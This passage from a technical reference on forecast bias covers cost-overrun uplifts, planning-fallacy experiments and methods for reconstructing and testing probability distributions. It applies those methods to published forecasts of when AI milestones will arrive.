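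| Bridges and tunnels | 23% | 55% | £123 million | £155 million |

The table separates two of the faults described at the start of this reference. The centre is furthest off for rail estimates, where the median project costs 40 percent more than estimated. But after correcting for that, a planner has to add only another 12 percent to go from the P50 to the P80. For bridges and tunnels, the centre is closer to the estimate, but the same step takes 26 percent because their costs are harder to predict. A planner who knew only the P80 uplifts, 57 percent for rail and 55 percent for bridges and tunnels, would think the two kinds of project had nearly the same problem.

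The method corrects an error without identifying its cause, so it works only if the new project resembles the old ones and estimators keep making the same mistakes. The department commissioned new evidence for *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020).

Readers can also misinterpret an uplift. In a note on its rail research, the Department for Transport points out that the research compares final costs with base estimates, leaving out any contingency the planners had already added. If a railway has a base estimate of £100 million and a contingency of £15 million, and ends up costing £120 million, its optimism bias by this measure is 20 percent, although it exceeded its full budget by only 4 percent.

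### Experiments on the planning fallacy

Psychologists have found similar errors in much smaller projects. The planning fallacy is the tendency to underestimate how long one's own task will take, even when similar tasks have run late before. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994), 37 psychology students estimated how long they would need to finish their theses. Their estimates averaged 33.9 days, with averages of 27.4 days if everything went as well as possible and 48.6 days if everything went as badly as possible. The theses took 55.5 days on average, about a week longer than the average worst-case estimate. About 30 percent of the students finished within their own estimates, so the estimates were effectively P30s.

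*The Planning Fallacy* (Brunnermeier, 2008) describes another of these experiments, in which more than 100 undergraduates predicted when they would finish two tasks that they expected to complete within a week. They were 70 to 74 percent certain of finishing on time. A bare date from someone planning their own work may therefore be closer to that person's P70 than to their median.

In later work, the three psychologists asked students for the dates by which they were 50, 75 and 99 percent sure to finish an academic project.

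| Stated probability of finishing by the date | Share who finished by then |
|---|---|
| 50% | 13% |
| 75% | 19% |
| 99% | 45% |

These results show that the students' estimates were centred too early and that their ranges were too narrow. If the ranges had only been too narrow, half of the students would still have finished by their 50 percent date. Estimates that were only centred too early wouldn't explain the results either. If completion times follow a lognormal distribution, a shift large enough to leave only 13 percent finished by the first date would still leave about 88 percent finished by the last, but only 45 percent had finished by then.

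Some students may have known how long the work would take but put it off, since there was no penalty for missing the dates they predicted. Procrastination would then explain why they finished late, but their forecasts would still have been too optimistic, because a predicted completion date should allow for procrastination.

The optimism disappeared when people forecast how long somebody else would take. These observers relied more on past experience, and when they imagined how the task might go, they were more likely to mention obstacles. But they were no more accurate, and tended to predict dates that were too late.

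### Why projects exceed their estimates

Flyvbjerg attributes the errors in large projects mainly to optimism bias, which is an honest mistake, and to strategic misrepresentation, in which promoters understate costs or overstate benefits to win approval. His figures for rail fit both explanations. Crikey's *Why do transport projects always run over cost estimates* (2013) reports that rail projects on average cost 44.7 percent more and carried 51.4 percent less traffic than forecast. Both errors make a railway look more attractive. If forecasting were merely difficult, the errors should be more balanced and forecasters should improve with practice, but he found no improvement over time. Road traffic, however, was 9.5 percent higher than forecast, and that error would have weakened the case for building.

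Changes in scope can also cause overruns. A city may approve a tram line with ten stops and build one with fourteen, and the extra cost is then weak evidence of how well anyone estimated the original line. Choosing the lowest estimate can also produce overruns, even when none of the estimators is biased. Suppose five firms estimate the cost of the same job, and their errors are independent, with a median of zero and a lognormal spread of σ = 0.3. The lowest of the five estimates is typically 29 percent below the true cost, so a client who accepts it should expect an overrun of about 40 percent.

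The four explanations predict different things, although the evidence needed to separate them is often missing.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Planning fallacy | Planners' estimates are too low even when they gain nothing from a low figure |
| Strategic understatement | Planners' private estimates are accurate, but their public ones are too low |
| Changes of scope | Projects built as first specified show no overrun |
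| Selection of the lowest estimate | The accepted estimates are too low, but the average of all the estimates is about right |

The student experiments are good evidence for the planning fallacy, because the students had little to gain by misleading anyone. But the experiments can't show how much of a railway's overrun has the same cause. GAO's *Assumptions, Sensitivity, and Risk Analysis* warns that advocates of a programme tend to underestimate its technical challenges, but they may do so out of enthusiasm or deliberately.

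Critics of Flyvbjerg's data argue that he compares the final bill with an early budget, set before planners had settled the design, and so counts later decisions about scope as forecasting errors. He and his co-authors reply that the right starting figure is the estimate officials had when they decided to build, because it informed that decision. They accept that scope changes and technical complexity raise costs, but say the root cause is planners' failure to allow for them.

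The two sides are partly answering different questions. Someone deciding whether to fund a railway needs to know what railways end up costing, including the usual additions. Someone judging an estimator's skill should exclude additions that the estimator could not have known about. The NASA figures show how much the answers can differ.

### Differences between project estimates and AI forecasts

Analysts can rank ratios for AI forecasts in much the same way, using ratios of waiting times when the forecasts are dates. They have to keep the original forecast when its author revises it, and they can't count events that have not yet happened as successes or leave them out. The published uplifts should not be applied to AI forecasts. Adding 40 percent to a predicted wait for AGI because railways cost 40 percent more than planned would be unjustified, since no one has shown that the two errors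 have a common cause, and AGI has no class of finished cases to rank.

A project's estimator also often belongs to the organisation doing the work, which can act to meet the estimate. Managers can drop features, add staff or release reserves, and they can spend money they turn out not to need. When IMAP came in $22.2 million below its baseline, NASA moved the money into the mission's operations. A project's outcome therefore depends partly on its forecast. Kokotajlo and Lifland have no comparable control over when a company builds a superhuman coder.

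Company targets are much closer to project estimates. OpenAI controls much of the work behind its March 2028 date for an automated AI researcher, and like a railway's promoters, it may benefit from an attractive forecast. It can also affect whether the target is met by moving computing power to the project or choosing how to measure success. Readers can reasonably suspect that the planning fallacy affects such a date.

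This argument is weaker against outside forecasters. They resemble the observers in the student experiments, who predicted that the students would finish later than they did. But those observers could draw on many past cases of familiar academic tasks, whereas nobody has seen AGI built before.

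## Deriving a spread from a few published numbers

Cost engineers usually have a project's whole S curve because they built it from ranges for each component, but readers of AI forecasts usually have only one to three numbers. To judge how surprising a later date would be, or to calculate an outcome percentile after the event, these readers have to rebuild the rest of the curve from the forecaster's numbers and their own assumptions.

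### Two percentiles

Two percentiles determine a lognormal distribution completely. Suppose a forecaster gives probability p₁ that the outcome is at most x₁ and probability p₂ that it is at most x₂. Let z₁ and z₂ be the values at which the standard normal CDF equals p₁ and p₂. (z is −0.67 for 25 percent, 0 for 50 percent, 0.84 for 80 percent and 1.64 for 95 percent.) Then

- σ = ln(x₂/x₁) / (z₂ − z₁)
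- μ = ln x₁ − z₁σ

*Enhanced Scenario-Based Method for Cost Risk Analysis* (Garvey, Flynn and colleagues, 2012) describes a defence programme whose estimators see a 70 percent chance that it will cost between $100 million and $155 million, and a 5 percent chance that it will cost more. That leaves a 25 percent chance that it will cost $100 million or less, so $100 million is the P25 and $155 million is the P95. The formulas give σ = 0.19, a median of about $114 million and a P80 of $133 million.

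For an arrival date, x is the waiting time from the day of the forecast, so the reader also needs the publication date.

### Halstead's forecast of an automated coder

In August 2026 Brendan Halstead, one of the AI Futures Project's forecasters, gave a 60 percent chance that an automated coder would arrive by January 2030 and an 80 percent chance by January 2035. The AI Futures Project reports that its model had produced 70 percent and nearly 90 percent for the same dates, which Halstead thought too confident.

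Counting from 16 August 2026, the start of each January is 3.38 and 8.38 years away. The z values for 60 and 80 percent are 0.253 and 0.842, so

- σ = ln(8.38/3.38) / (0.842 − 0.253) = 1.54
- μ = ln 3.38 − 0.253 × 1.54 = 0.83

The median wait is e^0.83, or about 2.3 years, which puts the median date in late November 2028.

The lognormal is not the only distribution that fits the forecast. Engineers often model the time until a component fails with a Weibull distribution, whose CDF is F(t) = 1 − exp(−(t/λ)^k). This CDF passes through Halstead's two points if k = 0.62 and λ = 3.89 years.

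| Percentile | Lognormal | Weibull |
|---|---|---|
| P10 | December 2026 | September 2026 |
| P25 | June 2027 | February 2027 |
| P50 | November 2028 | October 2028 |
| P60 (stated) | January 2030 | January 2030 |
| P80 (stated) | January 2035 | January 2035 |
| P90 | 2043 | 2041 |
| P95 | 2055 | 2049 |
| P99 | 2109 | 2072 |

The medians are less than two months apart because 50 percent is close to the 60 percent that Halstead stated, but the P95s are six years apart and the P99s are 37 years apart. At the early end, the Weibull curve implies a 10 percent chance of an automated coder within six weeks of the forecast. Halstead never stated this, so it more likely comes from the choice of curve than from his beliefs.

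A third possibility is that he puts some probability on "never". If that probability were 10 percent and the remaining 90 percent followed a lognormal, the median would be January 2029, only slightly later. But there would be no P95, because the CDF would level off at 90 percent.

Rounding has an even larger effect on the tail. Suppose Halstead's unrounded beliefs were 58 and 82 percent. The lognormal P95 would then fall in 2047. With 62 and 78 percent it would fall in 2072. The median would stay between the middle of 2028 and the spring of 2029 in both cases. His two numbers therefore fix the median to within several months, and they fix the dates between the P60 and the P80 fairly well. Anyone who quotes his P95 is mostly quoting their own choice of curve and the accident of rounding. (Halstead also posted a figure of his adjusted forecast, which is a better guide than a reconstruction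 wherever the two differ.)

The same calculation, applied to the model's probabilities, gives σ = 1.2 and a median in June 2028 if "nearly 90" means 90. Halstead's adjustment moved the median about half a year later. It also raised σ to 1.54, a larger change that comparing the medians would not show.

His figures are conditional on progress going as fast as is technically feasible, and they may be out of date. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project published an update titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 below 50 percent, though not far below. He added that, assuming nobody slows development, he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to such a system existed by the end of 2028. The two-percentile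 formulas don't apply to these two statements, because "surprised but not shocked" has no agreed probability and something close to a full automated researcher may arrive well before a full one.

### A median with a mean or a mode

A forecaster who publishes a median together with a mean or a mode has also revealed a spread, provided the distribution is lognormal. Rearranging the formulas for the mean and mode gives

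- σ = √(2 ln(mean/median))
- σ = √(ln(median/mode))

The first formula can be checked against data from Garvey and colleagues, who divided the final cost of each of 50 finished US Navy programmes by the estimate made around the start of full development, after adjusting for changes in the quantity ordered. The ratios had a mean of 1.36 and a median of 1.18, which implies σ = 0.53. Their standard deviation was 0.69, which together with the mean implies σ = 0.48. The two values would be identical if the data were exactly lognormal. The difference matters little here, because the first value predicts that 38 percent of programmes would stay within their estimates and the second predicts 34 percent.

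The mode is a less reliable basis for estimating σ. The σ of 0.61 calculated earlier for Kokotajlo depends on assuming that his mode was in mid-2027 and his median in mid-2028. If his mode was at the start of 2027, σ rises to 0.79 and the P90 is 7.5 times the P10. If it was at the end of 2027, σ falls to 0.41 and the P90 is 2.9 times the P10. A forecast given only as a year is too imprecise for this formula when the mode and median are only a year apart.

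### A median and a range

Medical researchers who combine the results of many trials often need a standard deviation that a trial's report left out. If the report gives the smallest and largest values among n patients, one common formula is

SD ≈ (maximum − minimum) / (2Φ⁻¹((n − 0.375)/(n + 0.25)))

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a z value. The denominator is the number of standard deviations the range of a normal sample typically covers, which is about 3.9 for 25 patients, 5.0 for 100 and 6.5 for 1,000. If the report gives quartiles instead, dividing the distance between them by 1.35 estimates the standard deviation for large samples. The median helps to estimate the missing mean and check for skew, since it should lie near the middle of the range in a normal sample.

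These formulas fail when the data are strongly skewed, because one extreme value sets the range. The 2023 survey's answers about all tasks are severely skewed, with a mean of 1,310 years and a median of 20, so a formula that used the maximum would reflect only a handful of respondents. Taking logarithms first helps with ordinary skew, but the maximum is still sensitive to a single extreme answer.

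A single forecaster's range has no sample size, so σ depends on how much probability the range is taken to cover. Suppose someone expects an event in "2 to 20 years". If the range covers 80 percent of the person's probability, with 10 percent beyond each end, σ is 0.90. If it was meant to cover 98 percent, σ is 0.49. At the 60 to 85 percent coverage mentioned above for experts' cost ranges, σ would be between 0.80 and 1.37. These last two values describe how uncertain the forecaster should have been, which may be more than the forecaster believed.

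### A single number

A reader who has only one published number must assume both its percentile and the spread around it. Garvey and colleagues' scenario-based method for defence costs makes both assumptions explicit. GAO mentions it as one alternative to simulating every component.

1. Take the point estimate, without any reserve for risks.
2. Assume a probability α that the final cost will not exceed it.
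3. Choose a coefficient of variation (CV), the standard deviation divided by the mean, from finished programmes.
4. Calculate σ = √(ln(1 + CV²)) and μ = ln(point estimate) − zσ, where z is the value for α.
5. Use the resulting curve to find any other percentile.

The method is named after a step that requires no statistics. The estimators describe a "protect scenario", in which the main known risks occur but not the worst imaginable combination of them, and estimate its cost. The curve then gives the probability that a budget of that size will be enough. In one of Garvey and colleagues' examples, the point estimate is $100 million, α is 25 percent and the CV is 0.30. The median cost is then $122 million, and a protect scenario costing $145 million is at about the 72nd percentile.

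The P80 in the same example is $156 million, but it depends heavily on both assumptions. The table below shows the P80 for a $100 million point estimate under other plausible values of those assumptions.

| | CV = 0.20 | CV = 0.30 | CV = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate is the P10 | $152 million | $187 million | $273 million |
| Point estimate is the P25 | $135 million | $156 million | $205 million |
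| Point estimate is the P50 | $118 million | $128 million | $149 million |

Garvey and colleagues recommend an α between 10 and 50 percent, but they call the evidence for that range anecdotal. Their data on Navy programmes give a firmer figure for one case. If cost ratios follow a lognormal with a mean of 1.36 and a standard deviation of 0.69, a ratio of 1 is at the 34th percentile, so the original estimates were typically P34s.

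Choosing a CV is not much simpler, because it depends on what counts as uncertainty. For the same 50 programmes, the CV was 0.51 adjusted for changes in quantity, 0.87 unadjusted, and 0.36 adjusted for both quantity changes and inflation. The Harpoon missile programme cost almost four times its estimate, and leaving out that one programme lowers the 0.51 to 0.45. Programmes that had reached the production decision had a CV of 0.26, partly because their totals included money already spent. CVs were also lower for programmes from the 1980s and 1990s, when inflation was steadier. Garvey and colleagues advise choosing from the high end of the historical range because estimators commonly assume too little variation.

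No comparable set of finished cases exists for the arrival of AGI, so the method yields very little. If a forecast gives only a date 18 months away, the P80 could be 27 months away, assuming the date is a median and σ is 0.5, or 36 years away, assuming it is a P10 and σ is 1.5. Both pairs of assumptions are within the range this reference has already used for AI dates.

Readers can do more with a forecast when the forecaster publishes the model's inputs. In its August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project described a simple way to predict when an automated coder will arrive, based on "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up coding at AI companies. Kokotajlo's median inputs were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months for uplift minus 1, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives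 an arrival date of May 2028.

Kokotajlo also discussed other values for these inputs. A doubling time of about 3.5 months, which fits staff surveys at Anthropic after a correction for one unusually capable model, would bring the date forward to November 2027. A current uplift of only 1.04, which he regarded as roughly a lower bound, would delay it to the spring of 2030, because uplift minus 1 would then need to double almost nine times. Changing one input at a time shows which matters most, but producing percentiles would also require a probability for each value and some account of how the inputs vary together.

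### Three percentiles

A third percentile can show that the assumed curve is wrong. Suppose a researcher gives a 10 percent chance that machines will be able to do all tasks within 5 years, a 50 percent chance within 20 years and a 90 percent chance within 50 years. These were the median answers in the 2023 survey. In a lognormal distribution, the P90 divided by the median must equal the median divided by the P10. Here the first ratio is 2.5 and the second is 4, so no lognormal fits all three points. A lognormal through the first two would put the P90 at 80 years.

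Other two-parameter families come closer for these numbers. A Weibull curve through the first two points has its P90 at 48 years, and a gamma distribution, another right-skewed curve with a floor at zero, has it at about 52.5. But in each of these families, too, the first two percentiles determine the third, and a different researcher's answers might fit neither.

One solution is a family with as many adjustable terms as there are published points. Keelin, Chrisman and Savage (2019), in *The Metalog Distributions and Extremely Accurate Sums of Lognormals in Closed Form*, describe metalogs as able to represent virtually any continuous shape. For a quantity that can't be negative, a three-term version is

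ln x = a + b ln(p/(1 − p)) + c(p − 0.5) ln(p/(1 − p))

Here x is the value at probability p. Substituting the three published pairs gives three linear equations for a, b and c, which can be solved by hand. For 5, 20 and 50 years, the solution is a = 3.00, b = 0.52 and c = −0.27. Some extreme triples produce a curve on which x does not always rise with p, so the user has to check for this.

An exact fit does not determine the values between and beyond the fitted points. The metalog gives a P75 of 33 years for the researcher's forecast, while a straight line between the 50 and 90 percent points gives 39. The metalog also gives a P95 of 66 years, although the researcher did not provide one.

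### Refitting the 2023 survey

Every respondent to the survey's timing questions gave three points, so its analysts had to choose a curve for each of thousands of sets of answers. In earlier analyses, including the published one, they fitted a gamma distribution to each respondent's answers and then averaged the curves. Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 answers to find out how much such choices affect the results.

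A gamma distribution has two parameters, shape and scale, so it can generally match only two of three points exactly. The analysts therefore chose the gamma that minimized the squared differences between the probabilities a respondent stated and those on the curve. Adamczewski found that when the answers were hard to fit, this procedure fitted two of the points well and the third very poorly. The poorly fitted point was always the 10 percent or the 90 percent point, never the 50 percent point.

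In one of his examples, a respondent gave a 90 percent chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98 percent, which left almost no room for failure. The two probabilities differ by only 10 percentage points, but the curve's odds are too high by a factor of 777. The respondent thought the event nine times as likely to happen by then as not, and the curve made it about 7,000 times as likely.

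Squared error allows this because it treats a move from 90 to 99.98 percent like a move from 50 to 60. Adamczewski recommends log loss instead:

−Σ[p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q)]

Here p is the respondent's probability at each point and q is the curve's. The penalty grows without limit as the curve approaches certainty about something the respondent doubted. A curve that gives 99.98 percent where the respondent said 90 adds about 26 times as much log loss, relative to a perfect fit, as one that gives 60 percent where the respondent said 50. Log loss removes the extreme errors in his examples, although a gamma distribution still can't pass through all three points.

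He therefore also used flexible curves that pass through every point. Their full mathematical details are proprietary to software he developed, but he released the fitted curves so that others can reproduce the analysis. He tried Weibull and generalized gamma distributions as well. Although the generalized gamma has three parameters, in his trials it could not match every set of three points a respondent might give.

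All this barely changed the combined forecast. He informally estimates that squared error had produced extremely poor fits for more than 15 percent of the answers. Most of the other fits were acceptable, but he admits he doesn't fully understand why the bad ones had so little effect on the total. The choice of loss function can still matter a great deal to anyone interested in a particular respondent.

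### Combining many forecasts into one

How an analyst combines the curves has a much larger effect. The earlier analysts averaged the respondents' probabilities for each year. Averaging the years for each probability would let a few enormous answers push the average beyond any useful date. Adamczewski used the median, which he says gives the same curve whether it is taken over probabilities or years.

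If three forecasters give an event a 2, 5 and 80 percent chance of happening by some early year, the mean is 29 percent and the median is 5 percent. If they give 20, 95 and 99 percent for a later year, the mean is 71 percent and the median is 95 percent. The median starts below the mean and ends above it, so it rises from low to high probability over a shorter time. The survey shows the same pattern for the automation of all occupations by 2080 or 2100, where respondents clustered near zero and near certainty. The mean falls between the clusters, where there are few respondents, and the median can shift quickly from one cluster to the other as the forecast year gets later.

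Statisticians can also combine forecasts with the geometric mean of the odds, which gives more weight to extreme views. If two forecasters say 1 and 10 percent, the ordinary mean is 5.5 percent and the geometric method gives 3.2. If the first says 0.1 percent instead, the ordinary mean barely changes, to 5.05, but the geometric method drops to 1.0. Adamczewski could not use this method for his headline result, because many curves reach values indistinguishable from 0 or 1, and a single such value can determine the result. When he capped extreme probabilities to avoid this, the geometric method roughly matched the ordinary mean if he limited all probabilities to between 10 and 90 percent. He thought this was an odd point at which to stop trusting respondents, because the survey had asked explicitly about the 10 and 90 percent points.

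He also pooled the question about all tasks with the one about all occupations, giving them equal weight. The table compares his result with the earlier method applied to each question separately. (For occupations, the published median was 2116 rather than 2110.)

| Analysis | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adamczewski, tasks and occupations pooled | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |
| Earlier method, tasks | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
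| Earlier method, occupations | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |

Pooling the answers and taking the median account for nearly all of the difference. Averaging probabilities over the pooled answers would have produced a curve between the two earlier ones, with an 80 percent date between 2110 and 2843. Adamczewski's 80 percent date, 2103, is earlier than both, and since curve fitting changed little, the median must be the main reason. The 50 percent date falls between 2047 and 2110, as expected from pooling.

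A reader who compares only the headline medians would see a delay of 26 years, from 2047 to 2073, although no respondent had changed an answer. Neither date is clearly the right one. Adamczewski is highly confident that the flexible curves are an improvement, but they made almost no difference to the result. He is moderately confident in pooling the questions and has very low confidence in the median, which he chose largely for convenience.

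### Disagreement between forecasters

A group's medians can be close together even when every member is very uncertain. Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder was mid-2028 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and Halstead's reconstructed median four months later was November 2028. The gap is about half a year. But Halstead's 80 percent range on the lognormal curve runs from December 2026 to 2043, more than thirty times as long, so the gap between the medians greatly understates the uncertainty.

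The reverse can also happen. Ten forecasters could each be nearly certain of a different year, so that their medians are widely scattered even though each forecaster's distribution is narrow.

If an analyst averages many lognormal forecasts with equal weight, the two kinds of variation add up as variances on the logarithmic scale:

pooled variance = average of the individual σ² + variance of the individual μ

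The survey's answers about all tasks permit a rough estimate of each part. The median answers for 10 and 90 percent probability were 5 and 50 years, which suggests a σ of about 0.90 for a typical respondent. Answers to the 50 percent question ranged from 7 years at the 15th percentile of respondents to 50 years at the 85th, which suggests a standard deviation of about 0.95 between the logarithms of their medians. Disagreement and individual uncertainty were therefore about equally large. Together they give √(0.90² + 0.95²), or 1.31. The P90 is 10 times the P10 for the typical respondent but about 28 times for the pooled forecast. (Lognormals fit these answers imperfectly, so the figures are approximate.)

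Which of these spreads to use depends on whose forecast is being judged. A test of whether individual researchers are overconfident has to use their own distributions, because the pooled curve also includes the disagreement between researchers, which would make them look less certain than they were. Someone with no reason to trust one researcher over another may reasonably use the pooled curve as their own forecast, and should then include that disagreement.

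The combined curve doesn't show how much the respondents disagreed. Adamczewski's pooled forecast gives a 20 percent chance by 2048, but the middle half of the individual probabilities for that year ranged from 1 to 60 percent. For 2103, the pooled figure is 80 percent and the middle half ranged from 25 to 100 percent. His chart shades this middle half to show the spread. Earlier charts showed a 95 percent confidence interval for the mean curve, which measures how much the mean might change with a different sample of researchers. That interval is narrow because there were so many respondents. A casual reader could mistake it for the range of expert opinion, but a band containing 95 percent of the individual curves would cover almost the entire chart.

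Agreement between methods raises a similar problem. The AI Futures Project estimated the date of an automated coder in three ways, from the growth of coding uplift, from AI companies' revenue and from the length of the tasks that AI can complete. The results were similar, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. The agreement is some evidence against a gross error in any one method. But all three feed into the same model of computing power and research progress, and the same people chose the inputs. The group acknowledges that its members may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their existing views. An error in the shared part of the model would move all three dates together, so the small differences between them would not reveal it.

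## What a test for optimism needs

Suppose a reader collects ten published dates for AI milestones, and seven of the milestones arrive late. If the dates were medians, the forecasters may have been optimistic about the pace of progress. If they were 30th percentiles, the forecasters expected seven in ten to arrive late. More data of the same kind would not show which reading is right. If 700 of 1,000 milestones arrived late, the dates could not be unbiased medians, but they could still be either biased medians or unbiased 30th percentiles.

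Schmidt, Katzfuss and Gneiting (2015), in *Interpretation of point forecasts with unknown directive*, studied this identification problem. They show how to estimate the percentile behind a series of forecasts, but only by assuming that each forecast made the best use of what the forecaster knew. If X is the forecast and Y the outcome, a sound forecast of percentile τ satisfies

E[(1(Y ≤ X) − τ) × W] = 0

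Here 1(Y ≤ X) is 1 if the outcome is at or below the forecast and 0 otherwise, and W is any quantity the forecaster knew at the time. If W is 1, τ is the share of outcomes at or below the forecast, which is 0.3 for the ten milestones.

Other choices of W can expose bad forecasts. If half of the milestones forecast for the next two years arrived by their dates, but only a tenth of the more distant ones did, the dates can't all be sound P30s, because the forecaster knew how distant each one was. This check can't detect a uniform bias. If every event has a lognormal wait with σ = 1, a forecaster who always publishes half the true median wait can't be distinguished from a sound forecaster of the 24th percentile unless the forecaster states in advance which percentile the dates represent.

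### Histograms of outcome percentiles

Statisticians call the outcome percentile, u = F(y), the probability integral transform, or PIT. It puts very different forecasts on one scale. In *Effective Ways to Build and Evaluate Individual Survival Distributions* (2018), Haider, Hoehn and colleagues describe two cancer patients who died after 43 and 48 months. The first death was early on that patient's predicted curve, at percentile 0.15, and the second was late, at 0.87.

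If the forecasts are calibrated, each fifth of the scale from 0 to 1 should contain about a fifth of the outcomes. The table shows the expected shares for a forecaster with various faults, calculated with lognormal waiting times.

| Fault | 0–0.2 | 0.2–0.4 | 0.4–0.6 | 0.6–0.8 | 0.8–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Too early (median of 10 months instead of 20, σ = 1) | 6% | 11% | 16% | 23% | 44% |
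| Too narrow (σ of 0.5 instead of 1) | 34% | 11% | 10% | 11% | 34% |
| Too wide (σ of 1 instead of 0.5) | 5% | 26% | 39% | 26% | 5% |
| Too early and too narrow | 13% | 7% | 8% | 11% | 61% |

Optimism about pace or cost therefore produces a histogram that rises to the right, and overconfidence produces a U-shaped one. For a test score, a high forecast is the optimistic one, so optimism puts the outcomes' percentiles near 0 instead.

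A mixed group can also produce a U-shaped histogram. If half the forecasters are much too early and the other half much too late, the pooled histogram looks like that of overconfident forecasters with no bias. Grouping the percentiles by forecaster can distinguish the two cases. A flat histogram doesn't mean that the forecasts are informative. In tests by Haider and colleagues, a method that gave every patient the same survival curve was almost perfectly calibrated on all eight datasets.

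Several standard tests measure how far a histogram is from flat. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the largest gap between the observed and expected cumulative shares, and the Anderson–Darling test gives more weight to gaps near 0 and 1, as *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) explains. Neither tests specifically for optimism, because a U-shaped histogram can fail both. The average percentile is a more direct test of optimism. It should be close to 0.5, with a standard error of 1/√(12n) for n independent forecasts. For the forecaster in the table whose only error is forecasting too early, the average would be about 0.69.

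### The sign test

A reader who knows only the stated medians can still count how many outcomes came before or after their medians. If the medians are unbiased, the number of late outcomes follows a binomial distribution with probability ½, like the number of heads in coin tosses. Ten tosses split seven to three or more unevenly 34 percent of the time. At the usual 5 percent threshold, ten forecasts show a bias only if at least nine outcomes fall on the same side of their medians.

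The same count works for any stated percentile. If the dates are sound P80s, the chance that five or more of ten events arrive late is 3 percent. Forecasts with too little spread can also produce this many late arrivals, so the reader should count how many events arrive before the P20 as well. Valentin (2026), in *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications*, warns against checking many percentiles without a correction. Ten independent checks at the 5 percent level would produce at least one false alarm about 40 percent of the time. A simple correction is to divide the threshold by the number of checks.

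### Scoring rules and the direction of error

The sign test ignores the size of each error. For a stated percentile, the matching penalty is the pinball loss. If q is the forecast of percentile τ and y is the outcome, the loss is

- τ(y − q) if the outcome is above the forecast
- (1 − τ)(q − y) if the outcome is below it

A P80 forecast receives 8 penalty points if the event happens ten months late and 2 if it happens ten months early, the four-to-one ratio described earlier.

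The total loss doesn't show whether the dates were too early or too late. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020) splits a related score for ranges into penalties for width, for forecasts that were too high and for forecasts that were too low. Splitting the loss on dates into early and late errors usefully describes the errors, but it doesn't test for bias. Delays have a long upper tail, so even a perfect median incurs more loss from late arrivals than from early ones. With σ = 1, the late errors add up to about 3.7 times the early ones.

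The logarithmic score uses the whole distribution. Its penalty is −ln f(y), where f is the forecaster's probability density and y is the actual wait. Suppose two lognormal forecasts have a median of 24 months, one with σ = 0.5 and the other with σ = 1. The narrower forecast has the smaller penalty if the event arrives at 24 months (3.4 against 4.1), but the larger penalty if it takes 72 months (6.9 against 5.8). To find the direction of error, a grader can multiply all the predicted waits by a common factor and look for the factor that gives the best average score. A factor above 1 means the predicted dates were too early. For lognormal forecasts with equal σ, the best factor is the geometric mean of the ratios of actual wait to predicted median wait.

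Many forecasting sites instead ask for the probability that something will happen by a deadline, and grade the answers with the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If half of a large set of events happen, a forecaster who gave each one 70 percent and a forecaster who gave each one 30 percent both get a Brier score of 0.29, even though the first expected too many events and the second too few. Squaring removes the sign of the gap, so a grader also needs the average probability minus the share of events that happened. This is +20 percentage points for the first forecaster and −20 for the second.

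Dillon, in *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*, found a real case of this on the forecasting site Metaculus. The Brier score for a set of AI questions was 0.2027, almost exactly the 0.2032 that perfectly calibrated forecasters would have expected. Yet the probabilities implied that about 17 events would happen, and only 11 did.

Scoring can also bias forecasts. A forecaster who will be graded only when an event happens, or when a distant deadline passes, may value the earlier reward more. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, prove that such a forecaster does best by overstating the probability of early arrival, even under a rule that otherwise rewards honesty. For an event with the same chance of happening in every year and a median wait of ten years, their formula implies that, with a very distant deadline, someone who discounts future rewards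 at 5 percent a year should report a median of about 5.8 years. They also report strong evidence from tournament data that forecasters respond to this incentive. But if an outcome can be ruled out early and confirmed only late, the same impatience leads forecasters to understate its probability.

### How many forecasts a test needs

A test has to be large enough to find a bias that exists. The usual standard is an 80 percent chance of detecting it (the power of the test) with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. If a share p of outcomes falls on one side of the stated median, a two-sided sign test needs about

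n = ((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5))²

independent forecasts. The second column below shows how wrong the medians would have to be to produce each share, for lognormal waits with σ = 1. The last column allows for correlation between forecasts, as explained below.

| Share arriving late | True median wait ÷ forecast median wait | Independent forecasts needed | Forecasts needed in correlated groups of ten |
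|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.3 | 20 | 74 |
| 70% | 1.7 | 47 | 174 |
| 60% | 1.3 | 194 | 718 |
| 55% | 1.1 | 783 | 2,898 |

If true median waits are 1.3 times as long as a forecaster states, the error matters in practice, but detecting it takes almost 200 independent forecasts. Testing only for late arrivals cuts the number of forecasts needed to detect a 70 percent share of them from 47 to 37. This is legitimate only if the tester chose the direction before seeing the outcomes.

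Detecting optimism takes fewer forecasts with full distributions than with medians alone. The sign test needs 28 forecasts to detect the forecaster whose median is 10 months instead of 20. A test of the average outcome percentile needs about 18, because it distinguishes an event just after the median from one far beyond the P90.

### Questions that share a trend

These numbers are valid only if each forecast can be wrong independently of the others, which is seldom true of AI forecasts. The dates for a benchmark record, an automated coder and a revenue milestone all depend on how quickly a few leading models improve. If someone bases ten forecasts on the same assumed growth rate and actual growth is slower, most of the ten events will be late, but the delays will mostly be evidence of that one mistake.

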